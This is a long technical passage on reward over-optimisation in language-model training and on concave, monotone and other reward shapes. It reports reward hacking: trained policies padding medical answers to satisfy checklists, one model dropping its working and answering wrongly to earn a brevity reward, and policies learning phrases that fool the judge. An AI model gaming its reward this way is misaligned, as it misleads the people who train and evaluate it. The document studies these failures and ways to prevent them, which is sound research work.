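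Over-optimisation also occurs with rewards built from criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical criteria, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers on a separate medical benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. A constant bias in either judge could not explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions. With science criteria, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

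### Error outside the data

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate over-optimisation. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to score answers higher the longer they get, without limit.

As an invented example, let *x* be a response's length in thousands of words, from 0 to 3, and let its true reward be 2*x* − *x*². The reward peaks at 1 when *x* = 1 and falls to −3 when *x* = 3. Judges score many responses without error, but only up to a certain length, and the lengths they score are evenly spread. Each fit continues beyond the data along its last line. The table shows the length a policy would choose if it maximised each fitted reward without a KL penalty.

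| Lengths in the data | Fitted reward | Length chosen | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.8 | linear | 3 | 3.71 | −3 |
| 0 to 0.8 | concave, two lines | 3 | 2.75 | −3 |
| 0 to 0.8 | concave, many lines | 3 | 1.84 | −3 |
| 0 to 1.2 | linear | 3 | 2.64 | −3 |
| 0 to 1.2 | concave, two lines | 3 | 1.38 | −3 |
| 0 to 1.2 | concave, many lines | about 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the data stop at 0.8, the policy produces the longest possible response under every fit. Concavity only reduces the prediction error, because it prevents the fitted reward from rising faster beyond the data than it did at the edge.

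When the data extend to a length of 1.2, they include some responses that are slightly too long. The concave fit with many lines starts to fall after 1, and a concave function that has started to fall in one direction can't rise again in that direction. The policy therefore stops near the best length, although no judge has scored a response longer than 1.2. A neural network fitted to the same data could have a second peak at 2.5.

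This protection depends on having enough lines. With two, the second line covers lengths from 0.6 to 1.2. It averages the rise before 1 with the fall after it, so its slope is still positive. With three lines of equal width, the last one is flat, and it slopes downwards only when there are four. Using few planes makes a reward readable and protects it from noise, but it can also hide the point beyond which further increases make the result worse.

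A developer could collect judgments slightly beyond the range of the current data and refit before training further. Gao and colleagues also favour collecting new feedback during training. Under their formula for reinforcement learning, dividing a run of total distance *d* into *k* rounds, each with a new proxy, would raise the final gold score by β*d* log *k*. This assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the rounds' distances sum to *d*.

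Extending a concave fit along its last plane is therefore the most optimistic choice that concavity allows. The most pessimistic choice requires a limit on how fast the reward can fall. In the example, the steepest slope is −4, so if the data stop at 800 words, the reward could fall from 0.96 by 4 per thousand words beyond that point. A policy that maximised this lower bound would stay at 800 words and get a true reward of 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. But it would never try anything longer than the judges had seen.

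Another cautious approach is to fit several reward models and use the lowest score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, with five models trained on the same data from different random starts. The lowest score overestimates the reward only if all five models do. Using the lowest score eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-*n* sampling, and also in reinforcement learning when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, a single model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

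A min-affine reward also takes a minimum, but each of its planes fits only its own region, so the minimum is not a cautious estimate. A developer could refit the concave reward to several resampled datasets and take the minimum over the refits, which would also be concave. But with accurate judgments up to a length of 0.8, every refit would be rising at that length, and the policy would still choose 3.

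Monotonicity makes this example worse. With data up to a length of 1.2, the best non-decreasing fit rises to 0.99 at a length of 0.9 and is flat up to 1.2. The constraint then requires a reward of at least 0.99 at a length of 3, where the true reward is −3. If the fit stays flat beyond the data, the policy gets the same reward for a length of 3 as for a length of 1. A developer should therefore impose monotonicity only on criteria for which more is better over the whole range the policy can reach.

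A simple model does not necessarily prevent this kind of error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A reward with a few planes over a few criteria is much simpler than these models, so it could rely even more heavily on whatever correlates with quality in the data.

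### Rewards that level off

Developers can also transform the reward model's output so that very high scores bring little extra reward. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the score *r* with

$$u = -\log\left(1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

where *r*ref is the score of a reference response that is already good. Below the reference, *u* rises almost as fast as *r*. Above it, *u* levels off at zero.

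Suppose the reward model gives two responses a 99% and a 99.9% chance of beating the reference. With a KL penalty of 1, training on the original scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 10. Training on the transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01. The smaller increase seems sensible, since people would hardly notice the difference between the responses and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

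Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the logistic function itself, 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*r* − *r*ref))), which stays between 0 and 1. They trained a small model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also learns a value function, and had another AI compare its responses with those it gave before this training. The trained model's length-adjusted win rate was 0.1% with the original scores, 47.6% with Wang and colleagues' transformation and 70.8% with the logistic function.

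The curve may not be the main reason for this improvement. Rescaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest scores seen so far, gave a win rate of 67.0%. Fu and colleagues think that much of the benefit comes from making the value function easier to learn. The logistic transformation helped less with GRPO, which does not use a learned value function.

Neither transformation makes a neural reward concave in its inputs. An increasing transformation also leaves the ranking unchanged, so a bad response with the highest score keeps the highest score. In the length example with data up to 0.8, optimising the linear fit with a KL penalty of 1 would multiply the probability of a 3,000-word response, relative to a 1,000-word one, by 11. If *r*ref is the fitted reward at the 85th percentile of the data, Wang and colleagues' transformation reduces this factor to 1.6, but optimising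 the true reward would give a factor of 0.02.

Transforming a weighted sum of criterion scores still lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, because responses with equal totals get equal rewards. Wang and colleagues avoid this by transforming the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness separately and then adding them. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each property, while another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their untransformed scores have the same total, but the transformed total favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

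The transformed total is concave and increasing in the two rewards. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on it were more often both helpful and harmless than policies trained on the ordinary sum, at every KL penalty strength tested. This is evidence for combining rewards concavely, although the two rewards were unconstrained neural networks.

### Criteria that compensate for one another

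A weighted sum gives a criterion the same credit whether it is easy or hard to meet. A policy can therefore score higher by adding easy material than by getting the most important decision right. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an experiment on medical questions in which a model did this.

Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Mentioning another checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer without altering its meaning changed the reward by about one point, so the effect of deleting the key advice was no larger than noise.

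They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the weighted sum and had an AI judge score it on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the proportion of credit the model earned on detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness uses physician-written criteria kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
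|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Grouped and rewritten, with failure conditions (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The model trained on the weighted sum covered more of the checklist, but its answers were much less appropriate. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but hardly improved appropriateness, so length alone does not explain the decline. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent learning.

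ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A response gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in that group and no failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, applies. The total reward is a weighted sum over the groups.

When verdicts are yes/no, requiring every criterion in a group to be met is the same as taking the minimum of the verdicts. Suppose a group has three criteria, and a policy meets two easy ones each 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time. If the verdicts are independent, the group earns credit with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 16%. Improving the hard criterion by one percentage point raises this probability by 0.81 points, compared with 0.18 for an easy criterion. With an equally weighted sum, a one-point improvement on any of the three would raise the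 expected reward by the same amount.

The minimum of graded scores is a concave and monotone function of them, so a min-affine reward can represent this kind of grouping. But a weighted sum is also concave and monotone, so these constraints would not have ruled out the reward that failed. The developer has to build in the minimum, or the data have to show that a high score on one criterion doesn't make up for a low score on another.

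The experiment is stronger evidence against the weighted sum than for grouping. A single overall score from the judge did as well as ProRubric, and so did giving partial credit within each group. None of these methods rewards each criterion separately, but all of them left the model far less appropriate than it was before training. One reason is that ProRubric still adds up the group scores, so a policy can raise its reward by adding material for one group while failing another.

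Putting every criterion into a single group would completely prevent high scores on some criteria from compensating for low scores on others, but it makes learning harder. In an experiment with a single group, about two thirds of the sets of responses that GRPO compares had the same reward for every response, so the policy learned nothing from those sets. Coverage fell to 33.5, while appropriateness was 36.9, about the same as with several groups.

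Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that compensation between reward components can mislead training even when every component is accurate. In their model, a policy can choose a behaviour that always earns an easy secondary reward, such as brevity, or one that earns the main reward less reliably, such as solving a problem. If the combined reward treats the two components equally, never falls when either rises, and is higher for one success than for none, then under an idealised version of GRPO the policy ends up choosing the easy behaviour, wherever it starts.

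This theorem also applies to some concave rewards. The sum of the two components' square roots meets all its conditions, so diminishing returns are not enough to escape its conclusion. The minimum of the two components does not meet the conditions, because succeeding only on brevity earns nothing. But the minimum doesn't favour solving the problem either, because in Li and colleagues' model the two behaviours succeed on both components equally often and so have the same expected reward.

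Li and colleagues' solution is to give credit for the secondary reward only when the policy earns the main one. With *P* for the main reward, *A* for the secondary one and a positive weight *w*, the following min-affine function gives the same rewards for yes/no outcomes:

$$\min\big((1+w)P,\; P + wA\big)$$

This reward is 1 for a correct but long answer, 1 + *w* for a correct and short one, and 0 for a wrong answer of any length. It has only two planes, is concave and monotone, and would also work for graded scores. Li and colleagues' results are the closest evidence that a reward of this shape can reduce over-optimisation in a language model, though they do not describe their method in these terms.

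They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with short answers. With the ordinary sum of the correctness and brevity rewards, it solved 22% of problems in at least one of four attempts. With their method it solved 58%, and its answers were 44% shorter than those of a model trained only for correctness. In another test, a smaller model trained on the sum was given the problem of finding the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. It answered "1" without any working, although the correct answer is 4. Lowering the weight on brevity delayed this collapse but did not prevent it.

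Other researchers have found similar failures. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yuan, Fan and colleagues added up rewards for accuracy, format and length. Within five training steps, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a question-answering model that learned to search often and produce plausible citations. Its training score stayed near 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

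Yuan and colleagues respond by increasing the weights of criteria that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 55.9% before training to 60.7%, whereas training with fixed weights lowered it to 37.5%. But, as with Focal Reward, the weights change during training, so an auditor would have to check the update rule as well as the weights.

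Yang and colleagues keep the weighted sum but leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on the same shortcut every time. In the science experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model, leaving out about half the criteria reduced the drop from the peak from 21.5 points to 16.4 and raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The reward averaged over many steps keeps the same shape, so this benefit does not come from a shape constraint.

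### Qualities that the reward omits

If a reward depends only on certain criterion scores, two responses with the same scores get the same reward, however much they differ in other ways, and constraining the reward's shape cannot change this.

For example, suppose the true reward is √*t* + √*b* for thoroughness *t* and brevity *b*, whose sum can't exceed 10, and the reward model includes only thoroughness. Any strictly increasing function of *t* is highest at *t* = 10, whether it is convex, linear or concave. The true reward there is 3.16, compared with 4.47 at *t* = *b* = 5.

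Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study over-optimisation in a world with limited resources. They give exact conditions under which optimising any incomplete reward indefinitely makes the true value arbitrarily low. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) compares the problem to an older result in economics, which is that workers shift their effort to the tasks that are easier to measure when an employer can't measure every task equally well.

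Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish omissions in a checklist from errors in grading. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model using medical checklists and a fairly accurate judge, which agreed with a panel of three stronger AI models on about 92% of criteria. When the panel compared the trained model's responses with the original model's using the checklists, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the checklists it preferred the original on 78.4%.

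On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the weight in the checklists was on things a response should contain, and less than 9% was on faults it should avoid. It is easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this correlation does not prove that the imbalance caused the decline.

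*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the same reversal to the weighted sum. Both explanations may be partly right. Changing how the same criteria count towards the reward recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and omissions from the checklists can't explain that third. But the rest of the loss remained, and ProRubric's failure conditions help by including some of the faults that the original checklists left out. Removing those conditions lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5.

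Fitting a reward to overall judgments can partly make up for a missing criterion, because judges see the whole response. In the example, if every response in the data uses the full budget of 10, brevity is always 10 − *t*. The judges' rewards, plotted against thoroughness alone, then rise until *t* = 5 and fall afterwards. A concave function can fit this shape, but a monotone one cannot. The protection is lost if the relationship between brevity and thoroughness changes. For example, a policy could write a moderately thorough but long-winded response, and the reward would not penalise the wasted words.

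Grading errors remain even when the checklist is complete. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and examined the criteria that the policy had learned to satisfy. On the medical task, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. With the more accurate judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In over a third of all errors, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them.

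Scoring a group of criteria by its minimum instead of its sum reduces the credit gained from false acceptances, but false rejections do more harm. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10% of unmet criteria and wrongly rejects 7% of met ones, and its errors are independent. A response that fails all five criteria in a group earns 10% of the credit on average under the sum and almost none under the minimum. But a response that meets all five gets full credit only about 70% of the time under the minimum. A policy can learn phrases that make the judge wrongly accept every criterion at once. The errors are then no longer independent, and the minimum offers much less protection.

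Developers can sometimes detect over-optimisation without a better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compare how probable the policy's responses are with and without the checklist in its prompt. The gap usually narrows as the policy learns to follow the criteria unprompted. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 training steps of the peak in quality as judged by the stronger models, while the training reward kept rising until near the end. When the gap stops narrowing, developers have a reason to stop training, but it doesn't show them which qualities the checklist leaves out.

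## Preferences that are not convex

If people's preferences are not concave, collecting more judgments only brings a concave reward closer to the best concave approximation of those preferences. The table shows concave fits to four invented preferences over one criterion with levels 0 to 4. Each fit minimizes squared error when all five levels are equally common.

| Preference | True rewards | Concave fit | Monotone fit |
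|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | −2, 1, 4, 7, 10 | exact |
| Either-or | 8, 4, 2, 5, 10 | 4.8, 5.3, 5.8, 6.3, 6.8 | 4.7, 4.7, 4.7, 5, 10 |
| Gains and losses | −5, −4, 0, 2, 3 | −5.5, −3, −0.5, 2, 3 | exact |
| Ideal middle level | 0, 3, 4, 3, 0 | exact | 0, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |

### Thresholds

Some work is worthless below a certain quality, such as a program that does not run. In the threshold example, only levels 3 and 4 have any value, but the concave fit is a straight line that adds 3 points per level. A policy therefore gains 6 points by improving an answer from level 0 to level 2, although the answer is still useless. The fit also misstates the value of taking risks. Under the fit, a policy that always reaches level 2 has the same average, 4, as one that reaches level 4 half the time and level 0 otherwise. Their true averages are 0 and 5.

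For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a donated kidney. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules, not all of which conflict with concavity. Three participants cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. This rule is concave, because the first dependant adds value and the rest add none. Four counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, the point at which they thought dialysis patients were in danger. The value of waiting time is then flat at first and rises later, which no concave function can fit.

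Several participants also ignored small differences between patients, which can produce preferences that no reward function represents. Suppose someone favours the patient who has waited longer, but if the waits differ by a year or less, favours the one with more dependants. Patient A has waited 3 years and has 2 dependants, B has waited 4 years and has 1, and C has waited 5 years and has none. This person prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers C to A because C has waited two years longer.

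If developers know where a threshold lies, they can replace the grade with a yes/no criterion for meeting it. The reward in the table's example is then linear. Averaging over people with different thresholds can also produce a concave reward. Suppose an answer is worth 10 to anyone whose threshold it meets, and 40% of people need level 1, 30% level 2, 20% level 3 and 10% level 4. The average values of levels 0 to 4 are then 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10, so the average reward is concave, although most of the individual rewards are not.

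### Either-or tastes

A reader may like a consistently casual reply or a consistently formal one, but not a mixture. In the either-or example, level 0 is casual, level 4 is formal and level 2 is an awkward mixture. The concave fit ranks level 2 above level 0, although level 2 is the worst of the five levels.

A concave fit can miss every good option when the true reward has more than one peak. Sankaranarayanan and Rengaswamy (2021), in *CDiNN*, fitted an input-convex network to the function sin(5*x*)/5 for *x* between −1 and 1, then looked for its minimum. With the signs flipped, the function is a reward with two almost equal peaks, 0.200 at *x* = −0.31 and 0.192 at *x* = 1. The fit, now concave, peaks at *x* = −0.5, where the true reward is only 0.12.

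Adding a criterion can sometimes solve the problem, but someone has to notice that it is missing. Suppose graders also score consistency from 0 to 4. The casual reply now has scores (0, 4), the formal one (4, 4) and the awkward mixture (2, 0). The point halfway between the two good replies is (2, 4), a consistently neutral reply, so a low reward for the awkward one no longer contradicts concavity.

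### Criteria that multiply

The value of a response sometimes depends on the product of two criteria. For instance, accuracy may be worth more in a clear explanation than in a confusing one. The product *x* × *y* is not concave, but the preference it represents is convex.

Suppose four responses have scores of (0, 0), (2, 2), (4, 4) and (5, 1), so their true rewards are 0, 4, 16 and 5. The closest concave fit gives −1.33, 6.67, 14.67 and 5. Because (2, 2) lies halfway between (0, 0) and (4, 4), a concave function must give it at least the average of their rewards. This raises the fitted reward at (2, 2) above the one at (5, 1), reversing their true order. A quasi-concave function can fit all four rewards exactly.

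### Gains and losses

People often judge an outcome against a reference point, such as the answer they expected. In cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose under risk, the value function is S-shaped, meaning convex for losses and concave for gains. In the table's example, the user expects level 2. Falling to level 1 lowers the value by 4 points, but falling further to level 0 lowers it by only 1 more.

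The concave fit subtracts 2.5 points for each of these steps, so it gives the same value, −3, to level 1 for certain and to an even chance of level 0 or level 2. The user would prefer the gamble, because its true average value is −2.5, compared with −4 for level 1.

If the reference point is known, a developer can measure shortfall and excess separately and fit one curve to each. An auditor can still read two curves, but users may have different expectations, so one reference point may not fit them all. Some utilities also change curvature twice. Zhang and colleagues mention a reported pattern that is concave, then convex, then concave again, and note that the points where the curvature changes are usually unknown.

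In *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026) show how to learn an S-shaped function from pairwise questions about gambles. They build the function from straight pieces, learn the gain and loss sides separately, and then ask further questions about the whole curve. They choose the questions by solving mixed-integer linear programmes, which contain either-or choices and can take much longer to solve than ordinary linear programmes. They tested the method on simulated answers.

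### An ideal middle level

When the best level is in the middle, as with feedback that should be neither harsh nor soft, the reward is not monotone but may be concave. The monotone fit in the table gives levels 1 to 4 the same reward, so a policy could move to level 4, where the true reward is 0.

Concavity requires the reward to fall at least as much with each step away from the ideal as with the step before. If people hardly distinguish between bad answers, the rewards might be 0, 1, 4, 1 and 0. The closest concave fit is then −0.3, 1.6, 3.4, 1.6 and −0.3, which peaks in the right place but is too flat.

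### People who disagree

If every person's reward is concave, the average of those rewards is concave too. But the usual Bradley-Terry fit does not recover the average, and the reward it produces may not be concave. Suppose two groups of equal size compare answers of five different lengths. Everyone always picks the answer they prefer, and every pair of lengths is equally common.

| | Length 0 | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 4 |
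|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for group A | 9 | 10 | 6 | 1 | −5 |
| Reward for group B | −5 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Average | 2 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Bradley-Terry fit | −0.42 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Concave Bradley-Terry fit | −0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | −0.42 |

Both groups have concave rewards, and length 2 has the highest average reward. But the Bradley-Terry fit has two peaks, with a dip at length 2.

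The dip appears because the fit depends on how often each answer wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* uses the term "hidden context" for causes of disagreement that are missing from the reward model's inputs, such as who the judge is or which instructions the judge received. The paper proves that, with hidden context, the fit ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each option wins against the others. Length 2 wins half its comparisons. Length 1 wins 62.5%, because both groups prefer it to length 0.

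Requiring concavity removes the dip but leaves lengths 1, 2 and 3 tied. It makes the fit worse at predicting choices but closer to the average reward. A poor fit to pooled comparisons therefore does not prove that individual preferences violate concavity.

The usual fit also gives too little weight to strong preferences. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) prove that when rewards are weighted sums of normally distributed features, this fit weights each user by how unpredictable their choices are. The weight is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all pairs, where *p* is the probability that the user picks the better option in a pair. Someone who picks the better option 60% of the time on every pair would count about five times as much as someone who does so 95% of the time.

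The proposed remedy is to minimise the number of wrongly predicted comparisons instead of the usual penalty. This recovers the ranking by average reward if people's differences from the average are symmetric. In a simulation with AI personas based on real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%.

This approach may need a lot of data. In the example, if judges made errors according to the Bradley-Terry model, length 2 would beat length 1 in only 50.6% of comparisons. Distinguishing this from an even split would take about 30,000 comparisons of that pair. The number of wrong predictions is also not a convex function of the rewards, so a concave fit would no longer be guaranteed to find the best solution.

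*Distributional Preference Learning* instead estimates a range of possible scores for each response. A developer can then penalise responses whose scores vary widely. In the paper's experiments, this greatly reduced how often the preference model favoured jailbroken responses, which a chatbot gives when a user gets it to ignore its safety training. If developers know which group each judge belongs to, they can also fit a concave reward to each group and average these rewards. The average is concave, but developers can't tell from comparisons alone how one group's reward scale compares with another's.

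### How concavity depends on the scale

Suppose helpfulness levels 1, 2 and 3 have rewards of 0, 2 and 5. The gain per point rises from 2 to 3, so the reward is not concave. If the developer relabels the levels as 1, 2 and 4, the gain per point falls from 2 to 1.5 and the reward becomes concave. Relabeling therefore changes whether the reward is concave without changing anyone's preferences.

Any increasing reward that depends on a single criterion becomes concave if the top of the criterion's scale is stretched enough. Labeling each level of the criterion with its reward makes the reward linear. Calling the reward for helpfulness concave is therefore meaningless until someone fixes the scale, and helpfulness has no natural scale.

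With two or more criteria, even the convexity of a preference depends on the scale. Suppose judges prefer responses with scores of (2, 0) and (0, 2) to one with (1, 1). This contradicts a convex preference, because (1, 1) is halfway between the other two. If the developer relabels level 2 as 4 on both criteria, the preferred responses move to (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their midpoint is now (2, 2), so the contradiction disappears. The relabeling keeps the levels in the same order, so it does not affect monotonicity.

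One solution is to tie the scale to something measurable, such as the number of factual errors or the share of experts who would accept the response. Concavity is then a claim about people that data can contradict. Another solution is to learn the labels along with the planes. A criterion with five grades has three free labels once the developer fixes the lowest and highest, so 89 such criteria would add 267 numbers for an auditor to read. Learned labels can account for any curvature within a single criterion, so concavity would restrict only how the criteria combine.

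### Experiments on convexity

Most of the experiments concern money, and their results are mixed. *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) develops an exact test of whether a set of choices fits some convex preference, and applies it to 103 people who had each made 37 choices between two gambles. A mixture of two gambles is a gamble that plays one or the other with given probabilities.

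Quah and Tang first required only that people prefer one gamble to another if it is more likely to exceed any given amount. The choices of 100 people fit some preference of this kind, and all 100 also fit a convex one. This may be because the 37 questions gave people few chances to contradict convexity. They then also required people to dislike spread in the outcomes. The table shows how many people passed when the test could discard some of each person's answers as mistakes.

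| Answers discarded, at most | Any preference that dislikes spread | Convex preference that dislikes spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 19 |
| 1 | 46 | 34 |
| 2 | 72 | 57 |
| 4 | 92 | 80 |

With one discarded answer, convexity excludes about a quarter of the people who would otherwise pass.

*A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment in which 65 people each made 20 decisions about how many paid data-entry tasks to do, from 1 to 10. Pay was not proportional to the number of tasks, so their choices could reveal preferences that were not concave. Fifty people chose consistently enough to rule out random choice, and 41 of these (82%) also passed a test for concave utility. When the researchers also assumed that an extra dollar always has the same value, 43 people passed without the concavity requirement, but only 24 of them passed with it.

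*A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023) found less support for concavity. Under expected utility, a concave utility for money implies risk aversion, but only 29.6% of the paired choices by 72 people were risk averse. Most were neither risk averse nor risk loving. Only two people made the same choice in all six versions of the task. Camerer's *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories* found signs of both quasi-concave and quasi-convex preferences over gambles.

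Another approach, used by Feldman and Rehbeck (2022), is to let people choose any mixture of two gambles. Many preferred a mixture to either gamble alone. A strictly convex preference predicts this, but there are other explanations. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that a sizable fraction of people vary their choices when the same question is repeated, even when one option is clearly better. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, suggests that people may also mix because of random errors or because they are unsure what they want.

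None of these experiments tested written responses. A preference for mixing gambles doesn't show that someone would like a blend of two writing styles.

### How to detect a failure

A developer can fit a concave reward and a less restricted one to the same comparisons, then see which better predicts held-out comparisons. Kitch and Shah use held-out data in a similar way to choose between linear and monotone rewards. If the less restricted reward predicts clearly better, concavity is probably wrong, but if it doesn't, there may be too little data to tell.

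For example, suppose level 1 beats level 0 in 60% of comparisons and level 2 beats level 1 in 70%. A concave fit has to use 65% for both. Detecting this violation from the average error on held-out data takes about 1,400 comparisons. Comparing the two win rates directly takes about 360, so it is better to test concavity where a violation seems likely than to rely on the average error.

A test with mixtures is even more direct. The developer chooses two responses, writes a third whose scores lie halfway between theirs, and asks judges to compare this blend with each of the original two. If the blend loses to both, the preference is not convex. If its true win rate against each is 40%, about 150 judgments per pair would usually be enough to detect the loss. The difficult part is writing a blend that has the right scores and isn't worse in some way the criteria don't measure.

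Purchase records usually can't replace this test. Afriat's theorem shows that they can't for ordinary budgets, and Quah and Tang extend the result to any budget for which the unaffordable baskets form a convex set, as can happen with volume discounts.

Quah and Tang's test can find contradictions in comparisons a developer already has. When every answer states a strict preference, it works as follows:

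1. List every response that won at least one comparison.
2. Keep a response on the list only if it beat some mixture of the responses on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 with the shorter list. If the list becomes empty, some convex preference fits the answers. If it stops shrinking before then, none does.

This works because under a convex preference, the worst response on the list is no better than any mixture of the listed responses. The worst response therefore can't have beaten any such mixture, so at least one response must drop out each time.

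Suppose a response with scores (10, 0) beat one with (6, 4), and a response with (0, 10) beat one with (4, 6). Both losers are mixtures of the two winners. A convex preference ranks a mixture at least as high as the worse of the two responses mixed, so whichever winner is worse could not have beaten its loser, and no convex preference fits. Looking for a single response that lost to both winners would miss this contradiction, because each loser here lost to only one of them.

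The test assumes that judges make no mistakes, so a developer has to allow for discarding some answers, as Quah and Tang did. It also can't detect violations of convexity in yes/no scores, because these are never mixtures of one another.

Developers can also use convexity to predict answers that judges haven't given yet. If judges prefer (10, 0) to (5, 5), a convex preference implies that they don't prefer (0, 10) to (5, 5). Developers can check this prediction with one more question.

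### Weaker assumptions and their cost

Quasi-concave rewards can represent thresholds on a single criterion, products of criteria, and a preference for an ideal middle level, however sharply the reward peaks there. They can also represent an S-shaped reward for one criterion, because any increasing function of one input is quasi-concave. They cannot represent either-or tastes, in which each of two options is better than a mixture of them.

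The concave Bradley-Terry fit requires *r*ⱼ ≤ *r*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ·(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) for every pair of responses. The quasi-concave version is

$$r_j \le r_i + \max\{0,\; g_i^{\top}(x_j - x_i)\}$$

For each ordered pair of responses *i* and *j*, either *j* is no better than *i*, or the plane at *i* must rise enough to reach *j*. With 100 responses, the problem contains 9,900 of these choices. Haskell and colleagues solve the corresponding problem as a mixed-integer linear programme or as a sequence of convex problems. If the ranking is already known, the choices are fixed and the constraints are linear.

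An auditor would read a list of planes, each with a minimum value. The auditor could still check the sign of each slope to see whether an undesirable property can raise the reward, and could find the reward's highest value with a short series of linear programmes. But the reward can be flat over large regions, where it gives a policy no guidance.

Adding quasi-concave rewards can also destroy quasi-concavity. Suppose a response earns 10 points for an accuracy of at least 3 and another 10 for a clarity of at least 3. Responses with (accuracy, clarity) scores of (4, 0) and (0, 4) each earn 10, but their midpoint, (2, 2), earns nothing. Developers therefore can't average several quasi-concave fits and be sure the result is quasi-concave, as they can with concave fits.

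**Differences of convex functions** can represent all the reward functions above, including either-or tastes. Sankaranarayanan and Rengaswamy's network subtracts one convex function from another, and any twice-differentiable function can be written this way. Assuming this form therefore rules out almost nothing, so by itself it does not reduce the feedback needed.

To find the best input, they replace one of the two convex functions with a tangent plane, solve the resulting linear programme, and repeat from the new point. Each round gives a result at least as good as the last, but the procedure can stop at a local optimum. If the reward is the sum of a min-affine part and a max-affine part, an auditor can avoid this problem by solving one linear programme for each plane in the max-affine part and taking the best result.

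The reward is harder to interpret because a positive slope on sycophancy in one part may cancel a negative slope in the other, so the auditor has to check combinations of slopes. With 3 planes in each part, there are up to 9 combinations, and with 27 in each, up to 729.

**Concavity in some inputs only** suits preferences that depend on the situation. A reward might be concave in thoroughness and brevity for each type of request, with no restriction on how it changes between types. If there are five types with three planes each, the auditor reads 15 planes and can run every check separately for each type. If the unrestricted input is the prompt text, as in the partly convex network that Amos and colleagues describe, the planes can differ for every prompt. An auditor could still find the criterion scores that maximize the reward for any one prompt, but no finite list of planes would describe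 the whole reward.
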